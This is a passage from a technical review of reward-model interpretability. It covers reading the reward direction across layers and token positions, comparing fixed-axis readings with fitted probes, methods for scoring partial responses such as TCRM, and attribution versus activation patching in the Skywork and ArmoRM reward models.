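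Nadaf also matched the two models' trajectories by fractional depth and compared their shapes. The correlations were 0.85 for helpfulness, 0.81 for safety and 0.84 for correctness, each on one representative pair. Nadaf presents them as a reason to run a larger study, not as a general result. That is sensible, because two curves that both rise can easily correlate this strongly even when their shapes differ. For example, if one model's gap grows linearly with depth $x$ and another's grows as $x^5$, the first reaches half its final value at a depth of 0.50 and the second at 0.87, but the correlation between them is 0.82.

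### Why a gap along the axis might appear late

The gap along $w_r$ in the Skywork model could rise late for three reasons. The model might not compute a preference until its last few layers, it might represent the preference earlier along other directions, or the gap might grow mainly because the whole residual stream grows.

The lens can miss information that lies along another direction. For example, let $w_r = (1, 0)$, and suppose that after layer 10 the chosen response has the state $(0, 3)$ and the rejected one has $(0, -3)$. The gap along $w_r$ is zero, although the second entry separates the responses. If layer 30 then copies the second entry into the first, the states become $(3, 3)$ and $(-3, -3)$, and the gap rises to 6. The lens correctly shows that the information enters the reward direction at layer 30, but not that it was already present after layer 10.

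There is some reason to expect this in real reward models. By the previous section's estimate, the head stays close to its random starting vector under one published set of training settings. The pretrained language model may already represent response quality in its middle layers, but nothing in pretraining would align that representation with a random vector chosen later. Reward training then has to make some layer write that information along $w_r$, and the loss is no lower if an earlier layer does it. The logit lens is better justified in this respect, because an ordinary language model learns its unembedding together with its layers throughout pretraining.

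Residual stream growth can have just as large an effect. Consider a five-layer model, and suppose for simplicity that the two responses always have states of equal length.

| Layer | Gap along $w_r$ | Length of each state | Gap divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 20 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 40 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 80 | 0.075 |

Half the final raw gap is 3.0, which the model reaches at the fourth layer, for a crystallisation depth of 0.8. Half the final divided gap is 0.0375, which it has already passed at the first layer, for a depth of 0.2. (RMSNorm's divisor differs from the length only by a constant factor, so it would give the same depths.)

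Both depths are correct, but they measure different things. The divided gap is proportional to the gap in scores that the head would produce if the model skipped its remaining layers, ignoring the norm's learned gains. This is what the logit lens is meant to show. The raw gap measures how much of the final sum is already in place. In the example, the last two layers write 4.5 of the final 6.0, or three quarters. The first layer's 0.2 remains in the sum but makes up only about 3 per cent of it. A late raw depth therefore shows that the late layers write most of the gap, even when the first layer's state would already have given a clear preference.

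Nadaf reports that the placement of the norm doesn't change the depths. The example shows that this can't be true of every model. It may be true of Skywork and ArmoRM, but Nadaf gives no recomputed depths, number of pairs or plot to support this.

One could check this with the states the library already stores. If Skywork's gap were a constant fraction of the length of its states, that length would have to roughly double over the last two or three layers to produce a depth of 0.90. If the length barely changes there, growth of the stream can't be the main explanation.

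Nadaf also finds that the last few MLP sublayers write the most along $w_r$. The lens gap at any layer is the sum of what the embedding and the sublayers up to that point have written along $w_r$, so the two results are not independent evidence of late formation.

### Fitting a new direction at each layer

Linear probing does not require one direction to work at every layer. The researcher collects states from a chosen layer, fits a new weight vector $v$ to predict a label, and tests it on held-out examples. For preference pairs, a common choice is logistic regression on the difference between the two states, usually with a small penalty on the length of $v$. Logistic regression minimises the same Bradley-Terry loss as reward training, so a preference probe at layer 15 is a reward head for that layer, trained with the rest of the model fixed.

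The probing results below come from language models without a reward head, so there was no $w_r$ to compare the probes with. The results can still show whether information about response quality is available at earlier layers.

#### Correctness

In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from which Liu and colleagues trained Skywork's 8B reward model. They had it solve competition problems from the MATH dataset and averaged its hidden states over the tokens of each solution. At each layer, they reduced these averages to the 50 dimensions along which they varied most, then fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was correct. In five-fold cross-validation on 3,000 instances, accuracy was about 80 per cent at every layer. The model solved 47 per cent of MATH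 problems on a single attempt in their later tests, so always guessing that a solution was wrong would be right only a little over half the time.

A classifier that detected reasoning errors as well from the first layer as from the last would be surprising, because the first layer has done very little computation. Part of the explanation is probably that the solutions are to different problems, so the classifier could do well by recognising easy problems from their vocabulary, without distinguishing a right answer from a wrong one to the same problem. That shortcut doesn't work on preference pairs, where both responses answer the same prompt.

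Guo and colleagues then built a small reward model, SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique), which does have to choose between answers to the same problem. For each token $t$, SWIFT joins the states from all layers into one long vector. A single linear map turns this vector into a reward $r_t$ and, after a sigmoid, a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The score of the whole solution is the weighted average

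$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

The linear map has separate weights for each layer, so SWIFT learns a different reward direction for every layer and adds up the readings. It has about 270,000 parameters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The researchers trained SWIFT on 6,000 problems with eight solutions each. Choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, it picked a correct one 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 53.4 per cent for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the reward model that Nadaf studied. SWIFT had the advantage of training on solutions by the same model to the same kind of problem. But it could not have succeeded by recognising easy problems, because it was comparing solutions to the same problem. The hidden states evidently contain information about which of several answers is right, but because SWIFT combines all the layers, this result doesn't show which layers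 contain it.

#### Preference in the middle and later layers

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used preference labels instead. They fitted probes at each layer of models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, at stages from pretraining to preference training. Accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers. The peak was above 75 per cent on Nectar, a large set of ranked chatbot answers, but around 60 per cent on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human choices between chatbot replies.

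Probes were about as accurate on pretrained models as on preference-trained ones, so most of what they could read was there before any preference training. The models are unlikely to have memorised the labels during pretraining, because a probe fitted to Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar, still reached 78.3 per cent accuracy.

They fitted a probe to 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and trained language models on those labels. They mostly read the final token of each response at the three layers just after the middle of the model. These layers are far earlier than the ones where Skywork's gap crosses its half-way point.

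The probe, at 60 per cent accuracy, probably has more room for improvement than Galatolo and Beloucif conclude. They consider it close to the ceiling because annotators of HH-RLHF agree with each other only about 63 per cent of the time. But suppose each annotator independently picks the better reply with probability $p$. Two annotators then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.63 when $p$ is about 0.755. A probe that always identified the better reply would therefore match a single annotator's label about 75 per cent of the time, well above the probe's 60 per cent.

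Similarity between hidden states also points to the later layers. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's hidden states for two responses were more alike when the responses had the same preference label than when they had different ones, and that this difference grew with depth. They compared whole states, so the result doesn't apply to any particular direction.

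#### When the best layer moves

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, fitted probes at every layer of three language models, using 10,000 pairs of chat responses from UltraFeedback. Before they did their own preference training, the probes were most accurate at layer 11 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (84.4 per cent), layer 19 in SmolLM3-3B (76.6 per cent) and layer 24 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct (89.0 per cent).

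They then trained each model with six preference methods and probed it again. In the Llama model, which has 28 layers, the best layer for reading preference stayed at 11 after PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF. After DPO it moved to layer 13, and accuracy fell to 80.3 per cent. After KTO, which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, it moved to layer 24, and accuracy rose to 95.8 per cent. If these results are right, the best layer can shift from about 40 to about 86 per cent of the way through the same model, depending on the training method.

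However, the accuracies may well be too high. Sinha and colleagues took the difference $\Delta$ between the chosen and rejected states of each pair and included it in their data set twice, once as $+\Delta$ with the label 1 and once as $-\Delta$ with the label 0. They don't state that they kept both copies of a pair in the same fold during cross-validation. If copies were split across folds, some test examples were training examples with the sign and label flipped.

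The first version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) made the same mistake by splitting the two copies of each pair, $+\Delta$ and $-\Delta$, at random between the training and test sets. A linear probe's output for $-\Delta$ is the negative of its output for $+\Delta$, so a probe that has memorised one copy also classifies the other correctly. With this split, the probe appeared to be 84.5 per cent accurate. With both copies of each pair kept on the same side of the split, the corrected accuracy is 61.5 per cent on 8,000 held-out HH-RLHF pairs (95 per cent confidence interval 60.5 to 62.6).

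The second version had erred in the opposite direction, reporting 56.5 per cent. Its code cut off the end of long conversations, the only place where the two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ. This made 7.7 per cent of the test pairs identical, and the code counted all of them as errors.

Kirin's corrected result provides little evidence about individual layers. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, is a looped transformer that runs the same stack of 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin recorded the normalised state at the end of each loop and averaged it over the last 384 tokens of the conversation. The 61.5 per cent result came from the last loop. The probe beat simple shortcuts such as choosing the longer reply, which was right in 51.8 per cent of pairs.

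Kirin also trained a small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately, and it reached 64.9 per cent on the same pairs. A low score for a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the states lack the information, since some of it may be in a form that can't be read from any single direction.

The published numbers don't show whether leakage affected Sinha and colleagues' results, or by how much. A comparison with Razin and colleagues' experiments gives some reason for suspicion. Their explicit reward models, with every parameter trained, averaged 75.2 per cent on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, well below the 84 and 89 per cent that Sinha and colleagues report for linear probes on untouched Llama and Qwen models. However, Razin and colleagues used only 2,000 training pairs and models of various sizes.

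Two details of Sinha and colleagues' method are also unclear. In the main text, they say they took the final token's state for each completion, but in the appendix they say they used the final token of the prompt. The appendix can't be literally right, because the two responses share a prompt and would have identical states there. They also say in the appendix that the pairs for each training method came from the "corresponding" version of UltraFeedback, so some of the differences between methods may be due to the data sets.

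### What a probe and the fixed axis each measure

Even without the doubtful figures, a reward model built on Llama very likely contains information about which response is better before its 29th layer, since similar language models have this information by their middle layers, before any reward training. More plausible explanations for Skywork's late depth are that the information lies along other directions in earlier layers, or that the residual stream grows sharply near the end.

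But a probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose the chosen responses in a data set tend to be longer. A probe at layer 10 could predict the labels fairly well from length, even if later layers remove any effect of length from the score. The fixed axis is more closely connected to the score, because whatever the stream contains along $w_r$ at layer 10 remains part of the final sum. Later layers can cancel it only by writing the opposite amount along $w_r$.

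The fixed axis also needs no labels and gives a reading for a single pair, while a probe needs hundreds or thousands of labeled pairs before it can give any reading. This makes the lens much more convenient for studying one surprising score, but a small reading at layer 10 doesn't necessarily mean that the layer lacks information.

Comparing Skywork's depth of 0.90 with the peak layer of a probe is also misleading because crystallisation depth depends on the size of the gap, while a probe's accuracy depends only on the gap's sign. In the five-layer example, the gap along $w_r$ is positive at every layer, so the fixed axis would rank the pair correctly from the first layer, even though the raw crystallisation depth is 0.8. Skywork's own axis might likewise rank most pairs correctly at layer 15, and the published depths can't rule this out.

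### A comparison on the same pairs

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to use the fixed axis and fitted probes on the same reward model, the same pairs and the same token, and score both by how often they choose the preferred response. At each layer of Skywork, they would apply the final norm and the head to the stored state, then fit a new probe to one set of pairs and test both methods on another. The possible explanations predict different results in the middle layers:

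| Explanation for the late rise | Accuracy of $w_r$ after the norm | Accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| The information is absent | About 50% | About 50% |
| It lies along other directions | About 50% | Well above 50% |
| It lies along $w_r$, and the stream grows later | Well above 50%, with a gap near its final size | Well above 50% |

In practice, $w_r$ would probably score somewhat above chance, and the probe would score higher. If both stayed near 50 per cent at the final token, the information might still be at other tokens, so the researchers should also fit a probe to states averaged over the response.

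The roughly 695 RewardBench pairs that Nadaf used are too few to train a reliable linear probe on states with 4,096 dimensions. With fewer pairs than dimensions, a probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even shuffled ones. Researchers would need tens of thousands of pairs, or they could first reduce the states to fewer dimensions, as Guo and colleagues did. Keeping all pairs that share a prompt on the same side of the train-test split would avoid Kirin's original mistake.

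A second set of probes could predict the reward model's final gap instead of the human label, which would be the closest equivalent of the tuned lens. Skywork ranks most pairs correctly, so the two kinds of probe should mostly agree, and the informative pairs are the ones it ranks incorrectly. If a probe for the human label at layer 15 often chose the right response on those pairs, the model's middle layers would contain useful information that its final score did not reflect.

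## Reading the reward direction at other token positions

The final norm and reward head can turn the hidden state at any token into a number. Huang and colleagues computed this number for every response token but used only the last one. Anyone who wants to know which words raised or lowered a score would want to use the earlier ones too.

### Finding the final token

Under causal attention, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the score at the tenth token can't reflect a mistake at the eleventh. Developers therefore use the final token's score. Shorter responses in a batch are followed by padding, so the code has to find each response's final token. Huang and colleagues search for the first padding token and step back by one. This works only if the padding token differs from the end-of-sequence token. When developers use one token for both, as many do, the search stops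 at the end-of-sequence token and steps back to the last word. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, this mistake would change the score from 0.65 to 0.24.

A response that reaches the length limit has no end-of-sequence token. Huang and colleagues call its reward undefined and describe a workaround that gives every such response a fixed score of −1. They suspect OpenAI's earlier summarisation project used this workaround.

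### Scores before the final token

In the same example, a small language model wrote a summary that began "Been with GF for 5" and ended "leave me alone?". The reward model's scores at the first six tokens were between −7.0 and −4.5. Near the end they rose to −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token. Huang and colleagues found that the unused scores, those before the final token, were almost always negative for every language model and reward model they tried, and they describe these scores as not valid.

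The minus signs mean little in themselves, because the constant $b$ shifts the values at all positions equally. The gap between early and final tokens doesn't depend on $b$, but it has no effect on the training loss.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) reports the same upward trend and a practical problem it causes. PPO uses a value model, which predicts the eventual reward from each token onwards, and developers often start it from a copy of the reward model. If the copied scores are too low at early tokens, those tokens appear to lead to better results than predicted, so PPO reinforces them too strongly. In the paper's experiments on competition mathematics, the language model's answers became shorter and its performance fell. Training the value model properly beforehand, together with a second change to PPO, raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition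 from 5.6 to 49.0.

Yuan and colleagues think early tokens score low because the response is still far from complete. That is plausible, but the loss doesn't require it. An upward trend in scores that appears in both good and bad responses also doesn't help tell them apart.

### Why the loss leaves these scores open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses can assign any score to a partial response. They study methods that steer a language model as it writes by adding a multiple of the partial response's score to the log-probability of each candidate next token.

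One preference pair is enough to see why the theorem holds. The prompt asks for the capital of Italy, the chosen response is "It is Rome" and the rejected one is "It is Milan". Suppose two reward models give these scores:

| Text so far | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| It | 1.4 | −5.0 |
| It is | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| It is Rome | 2.1 | −4.0 |
| It is Rome, end-of-sequence token | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| It is Milan | 1.1 | 6.0 |
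| It is Milan, end-of-sequence token | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both models score the chosen response 1.2 above the rejected one, so both have a loss of about 0.26. But after three words, model P scores Rome above Milan and model Q scores Milan above Rome by 10 points.

The training loss uses only texts that end with the end-of-sequence token. We can therefore add an arbitrary number to any reward model's score for every other text without changing the loss, however many training pairs there are. Without the token, "Rome" could be both a complete response and the beginning of "Rome, Georgia", and training on the complete response would then constrain the score of the partial one.

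Rashid and colleagues give a slightly different proof. They write each full score as a sum of rewards for individual tokens, which leaves far more unknowns than equations. In the extreme case, every token before the last has a reward of zero, and a method that steers by these rewards has no effect until the last token.

### What shared weights may still constrain

The theorem treats a reward model as a table in which every entry can change independently. A transformer's scores can't, because the same layers and head process every token. Razin and colleagues analyze a head trained on fixed states and give a formula for how one training step changes the score of a new response. The formula works for any state, including one in the middle of a response. If the state after "It is Rome" resembles the state one token later, training that raises the later state's score will tend to raise the earlier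 one's too.

Training also shapes the middle tokens' states directly, because the final token attends to them. These states need to hold information that attention can use, which doesn't require a high projection onto $w_r$. The last layer's output at a middle token doesn't affect the reward, since no later layer can carry it to the final token.

The evidence from Rashid and colleagues is mixed. They divided 40 pairs of summaries into four equal groups, cut the summaries in three groups to 25, 50 and 75 per cent of their length, and left the fourth group whole. Two people then chose the more promising summary in each pair. An ordinary reward model agreed with them on 50, 43 and 50 per cent of the shortened pairs, excluding ties, and on 80 per cent of the full ones. The theorem gives reason to fear this result, but each length had at most 20 judgements.

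In another of their experiments, though, partial scores were useful. Steering a summarisation model with an ordinary reward model raised the average reward of its summaries from −0.11 to 1.57, as measured by a separate reward model. Part of the gain may come from picking the best-scoring token at every step, since the unsteered model sampled its tokens at random. When the researchers also trained the reward model on partial responses and picked tokens the same way, the average rose to 2.06. Their reward model was built on DeBERTa, whose tokens attend in both directions, so they got partial scores by running it on shortened texts, not by reading a causal model partway through.

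### Training the other tokens

If the loss doesn't constrain the middle of a response, a developer can add terms that do. Rashid and colleagues' method treats each partial chosen response as better than the rejected response cut to the same length. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between the scores of two partial responses then gives the probability that the first, once complete, will be preferred to the second.

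Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, proposes Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), which makes the score at each token a prediction of the final score. Let $r_k$ be the score at token $k$ of a response and $r_K$ the score at its final token. TCRM keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds two terms for each response:

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(r_k - \text{sg}[r_K]\right)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(r_{k-1} - \text{sg}[r_k]\right)^2$$

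Here sg (stop-gradient) means that the optimiser treats the bracketed score as a constant. Training then pulls earlier scores towards later ones without pulling later scores towards earlier ones. In the main experiments, the lookahead term has a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness term 0.1.

The lookahead term is a squared error, and the best guess under squared error is the mean. Suppose half the responses that begin in a certain way end up with a score of 4 and half with 0. Guessing 2 gives an average squared error of 4, while guessing 3 gives 5. In general, for a guess $f$,

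$$E\left[(r_K - f)^2 \mid \text{text so far}\right] = \text{Var}(r_K \mid \text{text so far}) + \left(E[r_K \mid \text{text so far}] - f\right)^2$$

The variance doesn't depend on $f$, so the minimiser is the expected final score given the text so far.

The smoothness term gives the same result one step at a time. It trains the second-to-last token's score toward the expected final score, the score before that toward the expectation of that expectation, and so on back to the start. An average of averages is the overall average, so each score ends up at the final score expected from that token. This works only if the next score is held fixed while each score is trained toward it. If both could move, the best value for a middle score would be halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. Reinforcement learning researchers call the two terms the Monte Carlo and temporal-difference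 losses for training a value model.

The expectation depends on what writes the rest of the response. In TCRM, that is whatever produced the training data, so a weak opening can score well if responses that open that way usually turn out well.

#### What the ordinary models did

Nikulkov trained reward models from six Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B on Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2, the cleaned version of Liu and colleagues' data. He kept 10 per cent of the pairs for testing. For each pair, he compared the scores at the final tokens and then the scores halfway through each response. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. The "implicit" columns are for reward models without a head, trained with ImplicitPRM, a DPO-style method from 2024.

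| Base model | Final: ordinary | Final: TCRM | Final: implicit | Middle: ordinary | Middle: TCRM | Middle: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 48.0 | 63.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 79.8 | 52.3 | 57.6 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 89.7 | 83.3 | 50.4 | 78.1 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 90.4 | 83.0 | 52.0 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 60.1 | 88.7 | 79.7 |
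| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 93.6 | 82.6 | 60.1 | 88.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 92.5 | 84.4 | 51.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 |

Five of the seven ordinary models were close to guessing halfway through the response. The two largest reached 60.1 per cent accuracy, which is too far above 50 to be chance in a test set of nearly 8,000 pairs. Shared weights therefore seem to give the middle tokens some meaning in large models, but the result is still poor for models that rank 93 per cent of full responses correctly.

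The largest gain for any one model was Llama's, from 51.1 to 84.7 per cent. The abstract gives the improvement as a rise from 50 to 88.9 per cent, but these figures come from different models. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 88.9, and its ordinary version already scored 60.1. Accuracy at the final token changed by at most 0.6 points.

An appendix reports a middle accuracy of 53.4 per cent for an ordinary Llama model with the same final accuracy of 92.6 per cent. If this was a second training run, as seems likely, two models with equal accuracy at the final token differed by more than 2 points in the middle. The near-chance results aren't limited to the Skywork data. Nikulkov trained Llama models on three datasets and tested each on all three. Across the nine combinations, the ordinary models' middle accuracy ranged from 48.9 to 53.8 per cent.

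The low scores can't be due to a lack of information in the first half of a response, since TCRM learns from the same pairs. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found further evidence by cutting the Skywork responses short before training. A small reward model trained on the first half of each response scored 75.9 per cent on RewardBench, the same as one trained on full responses. One trained on only the first quarter scored 69.9. The half-response and full-response models had equal overall scores even though training on half-responses lowered accuracy on ordinary chat by about 8 points and raised it on reasoning by about 7.

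These results don't show that an ordinary reward model's middle states already contain the preference in a readable form, because Nikulkov and Qi et al. both retrained the model. Fitting a linear probe to an ordinary model's middle states would test this, as it would at earlier layers.

#### How the alternatives compare

The implicit models did much better than the ordinary ones at the middle of a response, losing only about 4 to 5 points relative to the final token. They did this without being trained specifically to score partial responses. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probability ratios, one for each token, and the loss adjusts all of them. The score of half a response is the sum up to that point.

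However, the implicit models were 6 to 11 points worse than ordinary models at the final token, and their middle accuracy barely improved with size. Nikulkov describes them as better than TCRM in the middle for small models and worse for large ones, which is broadly right, although they also beat TCRM by 3.5 points on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. He trained the implicit models with different software and a much lower learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

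Another way to train the middle tokens of a model with a head is TC-λ, which pulls each score towards a smoothed average of later ones. Maystre and colleagues designed it for text classification in 2025, and Nikulkov adapted it for reward models. It reached 86.3 per cent in the middle on the 14-billion-parameter model, almost as high as TCRM's 88.7, but only 62.0 per cent on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

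On Llama, the lookahead term alone gave a middle accuracy of 77.9 per cent at its usual weight, and the smoothness term alone gave 61.1. Much heavier weights reduce final accuracy, which fell from 92.7 to 72.8 per cent when the lookahead weight rose from 0.01 to 1. Nikulkov writes that final accuracy falls faster without the stop-gradient, but the published tables show the reverse for the lookahead term. At a weight of 0.1, final accuracy was 88.3 per cent with the stop-gradient and 90.8 without it, possibly because the labels were swapped.

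### Token-level score maps

One way to map a response is to colour each token by the change in score it brings, $d_k = r_k - r_{k-1}$. If the map starts from zero, the changes add up to the final score. This is true for any sequence of scores, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. In the example about Italy, the maps for models P and Q both have the right total, but P's shows "Rome" adding 0.6 points, while Q's shows "Rome" subtracting 7 and the end-of-sequence token adding 6.2.

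Nikulkov illustrates the difference training makes using a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The response gives 10 where it should give 8 and is otherwise correct. The ordinary model's scores jump up and down throughout. TCRM's score falls sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers over the correct numbers that follow. In a second response, all ten numbers are correct, and TCRM's score falls when the response continues to an eleventh.

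A test on many responses is more useful than a few well-chosen examples, which can make a poor map look good. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, or recognise that there isn't one. A TCRM model trained on mathematics, using only labels for whether the final answer was correct, averaged 44.9 out of 100, compared with 43.2 for the best implicit model. A TCRM model trained on the Skywork data scored 23.7, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on step-level labels scored 73.5. Temporal coherence helps to locate errors, but a sharp drop in the score is far from a reliable sign of one.

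TCRM's scores are also not quite the expectations they are meant to be. Nikulkov checked this in three ways:

- Early scores were too low for responses that people went on to choose and too high for those they rejected. This isn't a fault, because even a perfect forecast would look too cautious once the responses are sorted by how they turned out.
- The prediction error shrank along the response but didn't reach zero, since the score often jumps at the end-of-sequence token. Nikulkov regards this as natural, because until that token arrives the response might still continue.
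- The remaining error correlated with the current score. A true expectation would leave no such correlation. Here it was positive, so high scores tended to be too low and low scores too high, which suggests that the model doesn't use everything in the text so far.

Researchers can avoid reading the head in the middle of a response by dividing the final score among the tokens. *ABC*, a 2024 method by Chan and colleagues, divides the score according to how strongly the final token attends to each earlier one, but it scored only 24.7 on ProcessBench when Nikulkov applied it to the mathematics-trained TCRM model. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) describes a method that estimates each token's influence on the reward for a reasoning step. To limit the harm from attribution errors, the method gives every token in the step the same basic reward and adds a smaller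 amount based on the token's influence.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) stays closer to what reward models are trained to do, because it scores complete responses rather than positions within a response. The prompt asks for the greatest thing ever in one word, and the paper scores every token in the vocabulary as the entire answer. This gives about 128,000 scores for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma model. Most of these one-token responses, however, are unlike anything in the training data.

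### Averages over a response

Some methods average the hidden states over all the tokens of a response before projecting onto $w_r$. Because projection is linear, the result is the average of the projections at each token. Training constrains only the projection at the final token, which has 0.5% of the weight in the average for a 200-token response. If the final scores of two such responses differ by 3, the final tokens contribute 0.015 to the gap between the averages, and the other 199 positions contribute the rest.

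The scores at those positions vary a lot. In Nikulkov's ordinary Llama model, neighbouring tokens' scores typically differed by about 3 points, and a token's score typically differed from the final one by about 3.7. Averaging would cancel much of this variation if it were pure noise, and might reveal a weak preference that is undetectable at any single token, but it wouldn't cancel a consistent effect of length or vocabulary. Guo and colleagues' SWIFT avoids this problem by fitting its own weights to the states of all the tokens instead of using $w_r$.

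### Concept directions from another position

A concept direction also depends on the tokens whose activations are used to estimate it. A politeness direction estimated from the middle of responses can have a near-zero cosine with $w_r$ even if politeness affects the score. Information at a middle token reaches the final one through attention, and each attention head multiplies it by matrices that can change its direction.

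For example, let $w_r = (1, 0)$ and let the concept direction at a middle token be $c = (0, 1)$, so their cosine is zero. Suppose a later attention head copies the second entry of that token's state into the first entry of the final token's state. Adding $c$ at the middle token then moves the final token's state along $w_r$. If instead $c = (1, 0)$ but no later head reads that entry, the cosine is 1 but adding $c$ does not change the score. After the last layer, adding any vector to a middle token's state does not change the score either.

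Nadaf's library compares concept directions with $w_r$. This comparison is therefore easiest to justify when the concept direction comes from final tokens after the last layer and the norm's gains are folded into $w_r$. For a direction from anywhere else, a researcher would need to add it at the position it came from and measure the final score. Patching a sublayer at all positions at once also captures effects that pass through attention, but it can't show which token mattered.

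## Whether the components that write along the direction cause the preference

The sublayers write along $w_r$ at the final token, and the head reads the total. The sublayers that write the most do not necessarily cause the model's preference between two responses. Nadaf tested whether they do in Skywork and ArmoRM by ranking each model's 64 sublayers in two ways, by how much they write along $w_r$ and by how much the reward changes when their activations are swapped for others.

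### Attribution and patching on one pair

Let $o_k$ be the output of sublayer $k$ at the final token, counting the embedding as $o_0$. The final state is the sum of these outputs, so the gap between the two responses' projections splits in the same way:

$$w_r \cdot (h_c - h_r) = \sum_{k=0}^{64} a_k, \qquad a_k = w_r \cdot (o_{k,c} - o_{k,r})$$

The number $a_k$ is the sublayer's attribution for the pair. Splitting the score itself requires the final-norm corrections described earlier. In a Llama model, the embedding's attribution is zero if both responses end with the same end-of-sequence token. The first few layers will probably have small attributions too, because little information from the rest of the response has reached the last token by then.

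Nadaf's library has three modes of activation patching:

- *Noising* runs the preferred response and inserts the sublayer's output from the dispreferred one. If the score drops, the preference needed the original output.
- *Denoising* runs the dispreferred response and inserts the output from the preferred one. If the score rises, that output is enough to restore some of the preference.
- *Zero ablation* runs the preferred response with the sublayer's output set to zero, which is useful when there is no second text.

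The library measures the effect of noising as $w_r \cdot (h - h')$, where $h$ is the original final state and $h'$ is that state after the patch. Dividing this by the original gap gives a normalised effect, where 1 means the patch removed the whole preference.

Suppose the patch replaces sublayer $k$'s output at the final token only. Then

$$w_r \cdot (h - h') = a_k + \sum_{m>k} w_r \cdot (o_m - o'_m)$$

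where $o'_m$ is what a later sublayer writes after the patch. The first term is the direct effect, which is the attribution. The sum is the indirect effect, which arises because the later sublayers receive a different input. Patching measures the total effect, so it agrees with attribution only when the indirect effect is small.

### A network with a backup

A toy network with four components and no final norm shows how much the two measurements can differ. On the preferred response, component A writes +2 along $w_r$. Component B is a backup that writes +1.8 only if A's output is missing. Component C writes nothing along $w_r$, but D reads C's output and writes +3. On the dispreferred response, all four write nothing, so the gap is 5.

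| Component | Attribution | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| B (backup for A) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (feeds D) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Noising A reduces the gap by only 0.2 points because B replaces the rest of A's contribution. Noising C reduces it by 3 points, although C's attribution is zero. The attributions add up to the gap of 5 points, but the noising effects add up to 6.2 because noising C and noising D each remove the same 3 points.

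Noising A can have the same small effect if B is a counterweight instead of a backup. Suppose B always writes −0.9 times A's output. When A writes +2, B writes −1.8, so together they add 0.2. Noising A removes both amounts, and the score again falls by 0.2. Denoising distinguishes the two cases, because inserting A's output into the dispreferred run adds 2 points if B is a backup and 0.2 if it is a counterweight.

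*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction with its own toy model. In *erasure*, a later component cancels whatever an earlier one writes. In *self-repair*, the later component writes a replacement only when the earlier one is missing. Deleting the earlier component leaves the output unchanged in both cases.

### The two rankings in Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf computed attributions for 200 pairs in each of three dimensions and counted how often each component's attribution was among the ten largest. He then noised all 64 sublayers on the first pair in each dimension. The table gives the three components that were most often in the top ten and Spearman's rank correlation between the absolute attributions and the absolute patching effects. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

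| Model | Dimension | Most often in the top ten (of 200 pairs) | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Helpfulness | MLP 31 (199), MLP 30 (196), MLP 29 (186) | −0.445 | 0.0002 |
| Skywork | Correctness | MLP 31 (199), MLP 30 (195), MLP 28 (193) | −0.255 | 0.042 |
| Skywork | Safety | MLP 31 (198), MLP 30 (197), MLP 29 (193) | −0.067 | 0.598 |
| ArmoRM | Helpfulness | MLP 31 (196), MLP 30 (139), MLP 29 (112) | −0.282 | 0.024 |
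| ArmoRM | Correctness | MLP 31 (192), MLP 30 (152), attention 30 (110) | +0.125 | 0.325 |
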